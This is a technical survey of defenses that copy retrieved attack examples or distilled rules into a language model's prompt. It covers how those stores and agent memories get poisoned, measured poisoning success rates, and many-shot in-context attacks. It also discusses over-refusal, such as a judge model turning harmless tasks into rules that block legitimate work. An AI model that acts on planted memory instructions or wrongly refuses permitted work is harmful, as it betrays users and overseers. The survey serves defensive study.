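# Poisoning and Coverage Gaps in Retrieved Example Stores That Defend Language Models

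## How stored examples reach a model's prompt

A retrieved example store is a defense for large language models, the systems that write text in chatbots and AI agents. In the store, the defender keeps a searchable collection of past attacks, each with the right response. When a new request arrives, software finds the most similar attacks and copies them, with their responses, into the prompt, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The model then tends to follow these examples when it responds to the new request. Some entries in the store are verbatim exchanges. Newer systems keep short rules distilled from attacks, which are retrieved and copied into the prompt in the same way.

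### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's own user. The attacker can keep the same harmful request but present it as part of a role-play, encode it in a cipher or translate it into a language that safety training barely covered.

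A prompt injection exploits the mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. This injection is indirect because the candidate never uses the system themselves.

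The right response differs between the two cases, and *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) includes this difference in its problem statement. The model should refuse a harmful request, but when it encounters an injection it should finish the user's task and ignore the planted goal. An entry that demonstrates refusal therefore suits a jailbreak but would leave the recruiter with no scores.

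### Why examples in a prompt work, and why defenders use them

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Each example, a request paired with the desired response, is called a demonstration. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the term "in-context learning" familiar with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. Researchers still disagree about how in-context learning works. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists explanations based on Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning.

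A defender who learns of a new jailbreak could instead fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the attack to change its weights. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) object that frequent fine-tuning is expensive, can erase older abilities, and must be repeated for each specialized model an operator runs. Le and colleagues add that specialized safety training is expensive to update when the operator swaps the underlying model. Some defenders cannot fine-tune at all, because they rent a model through an interface that hides its weights. The store in Hu and Hooi's *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) is designed to work in that setting too. A new entry in an example store can take effect at the next request, and deleting it undoes the change.

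In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared retrieved examples with fine-tuning on a guard, a separate model that screens requests before the main model sees them. They gave one version of the guard the five most similar past attacks in its prompt, and fine-tuned another on observed attacks plus machine-written variants. Fine-tuning cut attacks the most of the five methods they compared and held up best against unfamiliar variants of the same strategies. Speed, cost and reversibility are therefore stronger reasons to use an example store than the number of attacks it blocks.

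### How the search picks entries

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, made so that similar texts get nearby lists. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common origin. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows u and v:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here θ is the angle between the two arrows. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because the formula divides by the arrows' lengths, only their directions affect the value.

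Real embeddings hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the store has three entries, each an arrow of length 1, and the query points at 10 degrees.

| Entry | Direction | Angle to the query | Cosine similarity | Retrieved with k = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 10° | 0.985 | Yes |
| B | 40° | 30° | 0.866 | Yes |
| C | 90° | 80° | 0.174 | No |

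Top-k retrieval ranks the entries by similarity to the query and returns the first k, here A and B. It sets no minimum similarity. If the query is at 180 degrees, the similarities are −1 for A, −0.766 for B and 0 for C, but the search still returns C and B. A harmless question about cooking can therefore bring attack examples into the prompt unless the designer adds a cutoff or a filter.

The scores are hard to interpret without knowing their scale. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rescales cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to (1 + cos θ)/2. This keeps the ranking the same, but entry C, which is almost at right angles to the query, would score 0.587.

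Choosing demonstrations by similarity began as a way to raise accuracy, with no security purpose. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 either the ten nearest or the ten farthest examples for each of 100 factual questions. It answered 46% correctly with the nearest and 31% with the farthest. The sample is small, but similar examples also outperformed random ones on other tasks in the study. Retrieving similar examples was not enough by itself to classify film reviews. Copying the majority label of the retrieved examples gave 50.2% accuracy, about the rate of guessing, while GPT-3 reached 92.0% with examples chosen by the same embedding model.

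Some systems search their stores without embeddings. In Hu and Hooi's system, a model assigns the request an attack label, such as a type of nested role-play, and the software fetches rules with the same label. If no label matches, a model ranks the rules by relevance, with keyword overlap as a last resort.

### The finished prompt

With A and B retrieved, the model receives a single text in roughly this order:

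| Part | Content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer safely; the examples show what to avoid | The defender |
| Entry A | A past attack, then a refusal | The store |
| Entry B | Another past attack, then a refusal | The store |
| New request | The text to answer now | The user |

Chen and colleagues use this layout with four entries. In a rule store, the text of the rules takes the place of the exchanges.

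The rows are there for human readers. As David C explains, a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and enforces no boundary between instructions and data, so a stored entry can steer the model just as an injected sentence can. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used demonstrations of refusal as a defense and demonstrations of compliance as an attack. A defender who fills a prompt from a store therefore has to trust the store's contents.

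### Scoring a defense

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful attempts that succeed. False refusal rate (FRR) is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. A defense can push ASR to zero by refusing everything, which is why Le and colleagues state their goal as the lowest attack success that still preserves most of the undefended agent's usefulness. Choi and colleagues fold both rates into one score:

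F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / ((1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR))

This is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks refused and the share of legitimate requests admitted, so a poor result on either side drags it down. (In most of machine learning, F1 combines precision and recall instead.)

Two hypothetical guards each face 100 attacks and 100 legitimate requests. Guard X lets 2 attacks through and refuses 90 legitimate requests. Guard Y lets 10 attacks through and refuses 5 legitimate requests. X looks five times better on ASR alone, at 2% against 10%. But X's F1 is 2(0.98)(0.10)/1.08, or about 18%, while Y's is 2(0.90)(0.95)/1.85, or about 92%.

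TrustAgent, one real counterpart to Guard X, inserts written safety principles into an agent's planning. Choi and colleagues tested it against jailbreaks that another model had refined over many attempts. Its ASR was 4.0%, its FRR 85.2% and its F1 25.6%.

False refusals also complicate the comparison with fine-tuning. The same researchers fine-tuned a guard on the interactions that had filled their store, then tested both guards on six attacks, leaving each attack out of the preparation for its own test. The fine-tuned guard let through 0.9% of attacks on average, compared with 12.7% for the store-based guard. But it refused 17.5% to 20.4% of legitimate requests, while the store-based guard refused 3.6% to 5.4%. Mean F1 was 88.9% for fine-tuning and 90.9% for the store. However, the store kept learning from the new attack during the test, while the fine-tuned guard stayed fixed. When the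 store was also frozen, its F1 was 84.8%, below the fine-tuned guard's.

F1 can also mislead, because it weights ASR and FRR equally regardless of how common attacks are. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a defense with an FRR of 5% rejects about fifty legitimate requests for every attack that arrives. If a single successful attack could do grave harm, ASR should count for more than it does in F1.

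ASR also depends on how the tester identifies a successful attack. Hu and Hooi measure it in two ways. They search answers for refusal phrases, and they have a model score the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 10, counting 7 or more as a success. They rely mainly on the scores because the phrase search can miss harmful answers when a defense inserts stock refusal phrases. Small differences in ASR between papers that use different judges therefore mean little.

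### From fixed examples to self-updating rules

In 2023, Wei and colleagues placed the same few refusal examples before every request, with no search. A short fixed list cannot contain an example of every attack, and Chen and colleagues later found that this defense helped only modestly against a jailbreak unlike its examples. In late 2024, Peng and colleagues equipped a guard with the five past attacks nearest to each request. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used retrieval for the main model's prompt on a larger scale, with a store of 50,000 harmful requests and refusals. The defender adds a batch of entries to this store for each newly identified attack.

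In 2026 several groups turned to systems that write their own rules. Le and colleagues have a model judge each finished task and turn harmful failures into policies. Hu and Hooi store rules of the form "if the request uses P, then D", where P describes the wrapper around a harmful request, such as a nested role-play, and D is the restriction to apply. The rule leaves out the harmful topic, so one entry can cover the same role-play whether it is about explosives or fraud.

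Choi and colleagues measured what distillation added in their own system. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, their guard scored an F1 of 60.5% with no store, 71.5% with raw past exchanges and 92.0% with the complete rule memory. Replacing raw exchanges with rules that stated only when to block cut ASR from 42.4% to 15.5% but raised FRR from 1.9% to 13.7%. FRR fell to about 4% once the system also learned from harmless requests that resembled the attacks. On agent tasks, the rules' advantage over raw exchanges was much smaller, 81.3% against 75.9%.

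### Where the defense can fail

Suppose A is the entry in the toy store that fits the request at 10 degrees. The defense can still fail in four ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

A write channel is any route by which content becomes an entry in the store. It may be direct, such as a developer's upload, or indirect, such as an ordinary conversation that a self-updating system later turns into a rule. Poisoning means causing the store to hold entries that serve an attacker. For example, an entry planted at 12 degrees would have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the request and would push B out of the top two.

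A planted entry does harm only if it changes the answer. The model also reads A and may follow it instead. A stale entry, one that was right when stored but no longer fits the policy, the model or the attacks in use, also may or may not change the answer. Entries can become stale without an attacker. For example, an operator may decide to allow a medical topic while old refusals about it remain in the store.

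A sound store can also return the wrong entries. If an attacker rewords the request so that its embedding moves to 80 degrees, the search returns C (0.985) and B (0.766). It leaves out A, whose score drops to 0.174, even though the attacker is still asking for the same thing.

A coverage gap is a class of attacks for which the store supplies no entry that changes the outcome. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can reword a request in endless ways. A store of examples or rules is meant to generalize further than such a list. When it fails to, the gap is easy to miss because top-k retrieval fills the prompt with k entries whether or not any of them applies.

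## System designs: who can write to the store

Each entry in a store has one part that the search compares with new requests to decide when to retrieve the entry, and another part that guides the model's answer. The two parts can come from different writers. In a store of past exchanges, for example, an attacker wrote the request and a model wrote the refusal.

An attack store with no attacks in it would defend against very little, so its operator needs text from strangers, which the operator of an ordinary database can shut out. The designs below therefore let hostile text in and rely on later steps to make it safe.

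### Safety Context Retrieval

Safety Context Retrieval (SCR), the method of Chen and colleagues, starts with harmful requests written without a jailbreak. A separate model, chosen because it reliably refuses such requests, answers each one. Each request and its refusal form one entry in the store. In the researchers' tests, the 50,000 starting requests came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Outside content first enters at this stage, because the dataset's creators supplied the requests and the algorithm doesn't check them.

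The store then grows with each new attack. The algorithm treats an attack as a wrapper, a, that turns a plain request p into a jailbreak a(p). The operator draws a batch of plain requests and adds one entry for each:

entry = [a(p), F(p)]

F, the refusing model, receives only the plain request, without the jailbreak wrapper, so the jailbreak cannot affect its answer. The researchers added 100 samples per attack. They suggest that the process can run automatically, with "minimal human auditing" of the refusals.

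The wrapper also comes from outside, and it gets less scrutiny than the refusals. An update starts after someone has reported and identified a jailbreak, but Chen and colleagues do not specify who may report one or what counts as confirmation. Their tests used samples from the benchmark that Peng and colleagues built, so nobody had to judge a report.

A false report could do harm even if every refusal in the batch were sound, because the search matches only on the stored request. One attack in the tests, ReNeLLM, disguises a harmful request as a table or piece of code to complete, so entries against it share much of their wording with honest requests to complete a table. If someone reported a common, harmless format as an attack, the update would attach refusals to that format too.

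Such a batch could be small. With only 8 to 16 examples of ReNeLLM in a store of 50,000 (about 0.03% at most), the search returned examples of the right attack almost every time. The same was true of another attack, Skeleton Key. Defenders can therefore respond to a new attack with very few examples, but a false reporter would benefit just as much.

At answering time, SCR copies whole entries into the prompt, so the model also reads whatever text a reported wrapper contained.

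### Membrane

Membrane, the guard built by Choi and colleagues, stores its rules in cells. Each cell records an attack strategy, the action requested, the kind of harm intended, a condition for blocking and a condition for allowing. One cell covers weapons requests presented as fiction or research. It blocks those that seek operational detail and allows similar-sounding ones, such as a request to brainstorm safety protocols. The strategy comes from a fixed list of eight families, with a ninth category for anything else.

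Membrane learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and the other harmless but similar. A verdict records whether the guard let the harmful request through, refused the harmless one or handled both correctly. In live traffic, users write these requests, which is how outside content enters.

In the researchers' live tests, a reviewer model from a different family than the guard gave the verdicts without seeing the benchmark's labels. Using the true labels instead changed the final F1 by at most 1.6 points per attack on HarmBench, so the reviewer's errors had little effect there. However, the attacks in those tests were meant to get past the guard, not to mislead the reviewer. The harmless half of each pair came from prepared test data. In a deployment, a model would have to generate that half, and Choi and colleagues leave this step for future work.

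A planner model then takes the verdict and the retrieved cells as input, and can create, update or delete a cell, or do nothing. An attacker might therefore weaken the store without adding a cell. If the reviewer wrongly finds that the guard refused a harmless request, the planner may widen a cell's condition for allowing requests, or delete the cell as misleading.

When the planner chooses to create or update, a writer model drafts the text. It does not control the cell's weight, w, which multiplies the similarity score in the search:

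score = w × (1 + cos θ) / 2

New cells from the learning process get a weight of w = 1, but an operator can give a lower weight to cells of unknown origin. At w = 0.1, a cell that matches the query perfectly scores 0.1, while a full-weight cell at right angles to the query scores 0.5, so the low-weight cell would almost never reach the prompt. This measure doesn't protect against false lessons that the learning process accepted, because they have full weight.

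Ordinary code validates each new cell before it enters the store, without using a language model. The code rejects a cell if it has the wrong format, would take the store past its limit of 200 cells, or has a cosine distance (1 − cos θ) of less than 0.15, or about 32 degrees, from an existing cell. In the toy store from earlier, the distance check would reject the entry planted at 12 degrees, because its distance from entry A is 0.022.

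The duplicate check favors the cell that was stored first. A false cell would block a sound new one within 32 degrees of it, unless the planner updated or deleted the false cell. A full store would also reject a cell for a new attack until the planner deleted an existing cell.

Choi and colleagues argue that an attacker would need many coherent fake interactions, each passing validation, to corrupt the store lastingly through the writer, and attack success barely changed in their own poisoning trials. But the checks they list cover format, duplication and capacity. A well-written falsehood can pass all of these, so the defense depends heavily on the verdict and the planner. A cell that passes goes live without a trial period.

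The system runs a last check when a request arrives. The search collects 15 candidate cells, and another model, the relevance critic, labels each one as applying, possibly applying or not applying. The system drops the cells labeled as not applying before the guard reads the rest. A cell that an intruder inserts straight into the database skips the writer and the validator, but the critic still has to label it as applying or possibly applying before it can reach the guard.

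But the critic cannot always keep a cell out. If it finds no cell that clearly applies, the guard receives the top five cells from the search with the critic's labels attached. If the filter leaves no cells, the guard still receives the top two.

### SED

Self-Evolving Defense (SED), by Le and colleagues, protects agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. Nothing can write to the store during a run. When the run ends, three components process the run in turn.

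| Component | What it does | Outside text it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Labels the run harmful or not. For a harmful run, it also describes the failure and quotes the evidence | The user's request and the web pages, emails or tool results in the run |
| Synthesizer | Turns a harmful run into at most three rules, each with a scope, warning signs and responses | The harmful run and the judge's diagnosis |
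| Organizer | Places each rule in a tree, where general rules sit above specific ones | None directly; it reads the proposed rule and related rules |

When the agent reads a sentence on a web page, the judge may quote it and the synthesizer may build a rule around it. In later runs, SED adds that rule to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), under a heading that labels the rules mandatory.

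Models rewrite the text before it becomes a rule, which should make it harder for an attacker to get exact wording into the store. The judge's input also distinguishes the parts of the run that came from the user from those that came from tools. But the finished rule has no field for its origin, so a later reader cannot tell from the rule alone whether it was based on a stranger's web page.

The judge determines whether anything enters the store. SED discards runs that the judge labels harmless, including refusals, so a harmful run that the judge misses produces no rule. The judge and the agent are separate calls to the same underlying model, so they may fail to recognize the same harms. Le and colleagues expect a stronger judge to help but did not test one.

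The judge can also mislabel harmless runs as harmful, which creates rules that should not exist. The researchers saw this on AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful agent tasks and harmless counterparts. Some harmless tasks involve steps that look criminal, such as paying an investigator through a hidden site on the Tor network. The judge labeled such runs harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks.

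The agent scored only slightly lower on the harmless tasks when the store kept learning from them (63.1%) than when the store was frozen (64.7%). But no one was attacking the system in that test. A user who wanted SED to refuse other people's work could submit many legitimate tasks that look suspicious, without a jailbreak.

The organizer starts by comparing the new rule's name with the names already in the tree. If the closest match has a similarity below 0.55, the rule goes to the top level without any model comparing it with the others. The least familiar rules therefore get the least review. For a closer match, a model has four options:

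- merge the rule into an existing one;
- make it the parent of a narrower rule;
- group it with related rules under a shared parent;
- add it at the top level.

When it groups rules, the organizer may also rewrite the parent so that it covers the newcomer.

Parents matter because SED retrieves the nearest parent of each rule it selects. The search ranks rules by the similarity between their full text and the request and selects three, with at most two from the same family (rules that share a parent).

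Suppose the four closest rules, X1 to X4, all belong to family X, and the fifth, Y1, belongs to family Y. SED selects X1, X2 and Y1, then adds the parents of X and Y, for five rules in total. The default settings also require a similarity of at least 0.70. The family limit stops near-copies in one family from taking all three places, but near-copies filed under two families could still do so. If a bad rule led the organizer to broaden a parent, SED would also add the broader text when it selected that parent's other children.

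A single rule can affect many runs. In the coding tests, the judge read 1,424 runs and labeled 96 of them harmful, and the system condensed those 96 runs into 23 rules. On HarmBench, SED retrieved one rule 303 times. That rule guards against a role-play that claims to switch off the model's restrictions.

### What each writer controls

The three designs give seven kinds of writer some influence over the store.

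| Writer | What it controls | Check it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The starting data, the settings, the choice of models and any manual edit | The operator's own procedures; the algorithms assume an honest operator |
| Author of an upstream dataset | The starting requests in SCR and the practice pairs in Membrane; also SED's first rules, if the operator builds them from collected attacks | SCR: no stated check on the requests. Membrane: the planner and the validator |
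| Person reporting attacks | The wrapper in a new batch of SCR entries | Someone must identify the attack, by an unspecified procedure. The light human review covers the refusals |
| Ordinary user | The request that Membrane or SED learns from | Membrane: the reviewer's verdict, the planner and the validator. SED: the judge and the organizer |
| Author of a web page or tool output | Text inside the run that SED's judge and synthesizer read | The judge and the organizer, with no separate check on the source |
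| Judging model | Whether an interaction counts as a failure, and in SED the diagnosis as well | SED: no second judge. Membrane: the planner can decline to act on the verdict |
| Intruder with database access | Any part of any entry, including its deletion | No check on the way in. Membrane's critic and weights can still limit what reaches the guard |

Automation has given more people a way to write to the store. In SCR, an ordinary user can reach the store only by reporting an attack. Membrane and SED can both learn from a user's request without a person approving what they learn. Web pages can reach SED more directly than Membrane, because Membrane screens a task before the agent reads anything. A web page's text would reach Membrane mainly if a user pasted it into a request.

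The designs also differ in the damage a bad entry would most likely cause. SCR stores refusals, and SED writes rules to prevent harm, so mistakes in either are likely to block too much. Membrane's cells also state what to allow, so a false condition could let an attack through. But an intruder with database access could add permissive entries to any of the three stores.

### Testing rules before they take effect

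Other designs give live users less direct access to the store. In *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes changes to an agent's rules, its memory of past safety failures, its system prompt and its tool permissions. A first check rejects changes that add unsupported restrictions, remove abilities unnecessarily or game the evaluation. The system then applies the remaining changes to a trial copy and measures its safety and usefulness. It adopts the copy only if the results meet its selection rule, and it keeps a record of rejected changes to guide later proposals.

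This would catch a rule that blocks a large share of ordinary work, which Membrane's validator would miss. But it is slower, since each change needs a new round of test runs, and the tests reveal only the problems that their tasks trigger. A false rule about a rare medical procedure could pass if no test task mentioned that procedure.

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) builds its rules from collected records of harmful and harmless agent runs. A model rewrites the harmful ones into new variants, for instance by splitting a goal into innocent-looking steps. For each harmful run, the system also finds the three most similar harmless runs and uses them to write an exemption to the new rule. Choi and colleagues point out that this process runs offline. People who only use the finished system therefore cannot write a rule directly, but those who supplied the records can. The system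 also cannot learn from a new attack until the operator adds it to those records.

### How often planted text reaches an agent's memory

A system's design shows which routes an attacker could use to write to the store, but not how often they would succeed. Research on general-purpose agents has measured some of these rates. These agents keep a long-term memory of facts, past tasks and procedures, which they fill partly from material they come across while working. Their memories have the same problem as attack stores, because a model decides what to save and later runs rely on what it saved.

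Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which text enters these memories:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- It follows a standing policy in its system prompt to save whatever seems useful.
- It summarizes a long session when the context fills up or the session ends, a step called compaction.
- It turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, or skill.

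SED most resembles the last of these, although its trigger is a harmful run and not a successful one.

The researchers trace these openings to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the models, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a passage came from. Two are in the prompts, which define too vaguely what is worth saving and contain no instruction to filter summaries by source.

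The other five weaknesses are in the surrounding software. Nothing validates a memory before the agent saves it, and text from every source shares one context. An outsider can trigger compaction by supplying long documents. Nothing inspects new skills either, and an agent that refines its own skills may add further steps to a poisoned one. Membrane's validator partly addresses the lack of validation, since it checks form. SED's organizer could have the last problem if it generalized from a bad rule.

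To measure the risk, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. The attacker is an outsider who can place text in a web page, email, file or tool result but cannot talk to the agent or access its memory directly. Each case has two stages. In the first, the agent does a task that exposes it to the planted text, and a model checks whether the attacker's instruction is now in memory. In the second, which is a new session, the agent receives a related request, and a model checks whether the stored instruction affects what it does.

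The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same language model. Their "attack success rate" measures only the first stage, getting the text into memory. The second figure covers only the cases that passed that stage, so multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that changed the agent's behavior. The table shows this calculation for each of the six classes of attack.

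| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored × acted on = both | Hermes: stored × acted on = both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | The same claim in several places, so that it seems important | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
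| Plausible fact | A false statement that looks worth saving | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
| False precedent | A fake record of a successful task | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
| Poisoned skill | A harmful step inside a task that the agent will turn into a skill | Not applicable | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

Averaged over the classes, about 5% of attempts succeeded at both stages on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. The agents share a model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and summarizes sooner. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. The plausible-facts route exists in both agents, but it worked about 55 times as often on Hermes.

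The table of writers above cannot provide such rates for SCR, Membrane or SED, but MPBench suggests which features to examine. SED automatically adds rules to the system prompt, as Hermes does with its memory, but it first selects them by similarity to the request. Membrane gives its cells to a separate guard after the critic has filtered them.

The benchmark also tested whether four tools that detect prompt injections could keep bad text out of memory. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 67.7% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless cases. It caught 84.4% of attacks with recognizable signs, such as an explicit command, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its overall detection rate from 38.3% to 47.7%. Screening new entries with such a detector would therefore miss many of the subtler attacks. Much of an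 attack store's legitimate content would also look like an attack to the detector.

These figures come from one language model. For some kinds of task, the researchers gave the agent the planted text in a labeled block instead of having the agent fetch it, so rates in real use may differ. They also excluded three situations that defensive stores face: attackers who are users of the agent, memories that several users share, and intruders who can edit the memory directly.

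*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only sends queries to an agent, and the agent's own processing of them creates harmful records in its memory. The targets were agents that reuse records of past tasks, so the result does not give a success rate for Membrane or SED. It shows that denying users direct access to a store is not enough to stop them from writing to it. A planted memory in a personal assistant may affect only the assistant's owner, but a defensive store that learns from one user's request applies the lesson to everyone the system serves.

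## Prompt experiments: how examples change a model's answers

Researchers can study how an entry changes a model's answer without a store or a search. They choose the examples themselves, place them in the prompt and count how often the model complies with harmful requests.

### Examples as evidence

In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model's answer depends on an implicit belief about which behavior the prompt calls for. Training sets the starting belief, called the prior, and each example shifts it. On this account, the model's answers change as if it were updating that belief by Bayes' rule, whether or not it reasons about doing so.

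Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of safe behavior, which is a 90% chance of a safe answer. Four bad examples then enter the prompt, each showing an assistant that complies with a harmful request. If each example is three times as likely under unsafe behavior as under safe behavior, it divides the odds by three:

odds after four examples = 9 / 3⁴ = 1/9

Odds of 1 to 9 mean a 10% chance of a safe answer. If each of the four examples favors unsafe behavior by only 1.2 to 1, the odds of a safe answer fall to 9 / 1.2⁴ = 4.34 to 1, or a chance of about 81%.

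| Bad examples | Chance of a safe answer at 3 to 1 each | At 1.2 to 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 86% |
| 3 | 25% | 84% |
| 4 | 10% | 81% |

Refusal examples have the opposite effect. If the prompt also holds two refusals that each favor safe behavior by 3:1, they cancel two of the strong bad examples and bring the chance of a safe answer back to 50%. A stronger prior also helps. Raising the starting odds from 9:1 to 81:1 lifts the chance of a safe answer from 90% to almost 99%, but an attacker can undo that gain with two more strong bad examples.

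Wei and colleagues proved a general version of this. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a harmful part, with weight λ, and a safe part, with weight 1 − λ. Each example supplies evidence of more than Δ, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To bring the risk of a harmful answer within ε of the purely harmful part's risk, it is enough to supply k harmful examples, where

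k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

For safe examples, 1 − λ replaces λ. With the numbers above (λ = 0.1 and Δ = ln 3) and ε = 0.01, seven harmful examples or five safe ones are enough. Defenders need fewer because an aligned model starts close to safe behavior. The number of examples needed depends on λ logarithmically, so if training makes the harmful part ten times smaller, the attacker needs only about two more examples.

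*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. Each prompt first showed the model as many as 128 examples of an assistant answering as, for instance, a psychopath or a narcissist would. As the number of examples grew, the model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then leveled off. A Bayesian formula predicted the answers on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas.

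Their formula differs from the calculation above only in that the evidence from N examples grows as N^(1−α), where α sets how quickly the effect of additional examples shrinks. If α were 0.5, four examples would count as two, and the strong examples in the table would leave a 50% chance of a safe answer instead of 10%. The researchers also changed the starting belief directly by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. The formula then predicted how many examples were needed to switch the model to the new persona, with a correlation of 0.97. However, it fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers, so it is of little use to an operator trying to predict the effect of one retrieved entry.

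The Bayesian formula's good fit does not establish that models are Bayesian, because other formulas fit about as well. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues fitted four formulas to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The formulas' average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula predicted best when fitted to the first 5% of a curve and extrapolated, but that test used small models trained on artificial data.

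The account still helps separate two effects of safety training. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version started with a lower prior for unsafe behavior, but with enough harmful examples, both versions reached the same level of unsafe behavior. Tuning had therefore reduced the initial likelihood of the behavior without making it harder to bring back.

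Besides diminishing returns, the worked numbers leave out the order of the examples and the instructions around them. They are also based on only two behaviors and on the assumption that every example is equally relevant to the request. Experiments have shown that several of these simplifications matter.

### Attack and defense by demonstration in 2023

Wei and colleagues' In-Context Attack (ICA) adds examples of compliance to the prompt, and their In-Context Defense (ICD) adds examples of refusal. The models they tested are now old, but the experiments still clearly show how the number of examples affects the results. The table gives ICA's success rate on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions.

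| Harmful examples | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | Too long for the prompt | 79% |
| 20 | Too long for the prompt | Too long for the prompt | 81% |

GPT-4's answers hardly changed with five examples but changed substantially as the number rose to fifteen, as one would expect from a model with a strong prior. A safety test with five examples would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

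ICD used only one or two refusals. Against nonsense suffixes that the researchers had optimized on other models, two refusals cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 60% to 4%. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewording the request, the rate fell only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna, but from 20% to 2% on GPT-4. When the attacker optimized the suffix with the refusals already in the prompt, the success rate averaged 40% across three models, compared with 65% without the defense. This last test is the most informative for a defender, because an attacker can often find out that a defense is in use.

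Wei and colleagues also tested the two methods against each other on Vicuna, with the defender's refusals first in the prompt and the attacker's examples after them.

| Refusals | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

These figures allow a rough check of the Bayesian account. If examples were independent pieces of evidence, two refusals would divide the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor regardless of the number of harmful examples. They divided the odds by about 9 with one harmful example, 1.5 with five and 5 with ten. The first factor is imprecise because it rests on a rate rounded to 1%, and averaging over easy and hard requests may explain part of the variation. Even so, a defender could not use these results to calculate how many refusals would neutralize one planted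 entry. The second refusal also added very little to the effect of the first.

### The same examples under different instructions

A store usually adds its examples to a prompt that already contains the operator's instructions. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how examples and instructions interact, using two system prompts. The role prompt describes the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, while the task prompt describes its task as giving helpful, accurate and safe responses. Both also include an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

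The researchers added three examples to each prompt, either ordinary exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or refusals of harmful requests. They applied six known jailbreaks to the 520 instructions in AdvBench, for 3,120 attempts per setup. The table shows the share of safe answers with each system prompt alone and the change in percentage points after adding examples.

| Model | Role prompt alone | + ordinary | + refusals | Task prompt alone | + ordinary | + refusals |
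|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0% | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1% | +4.7 | −10.7 |
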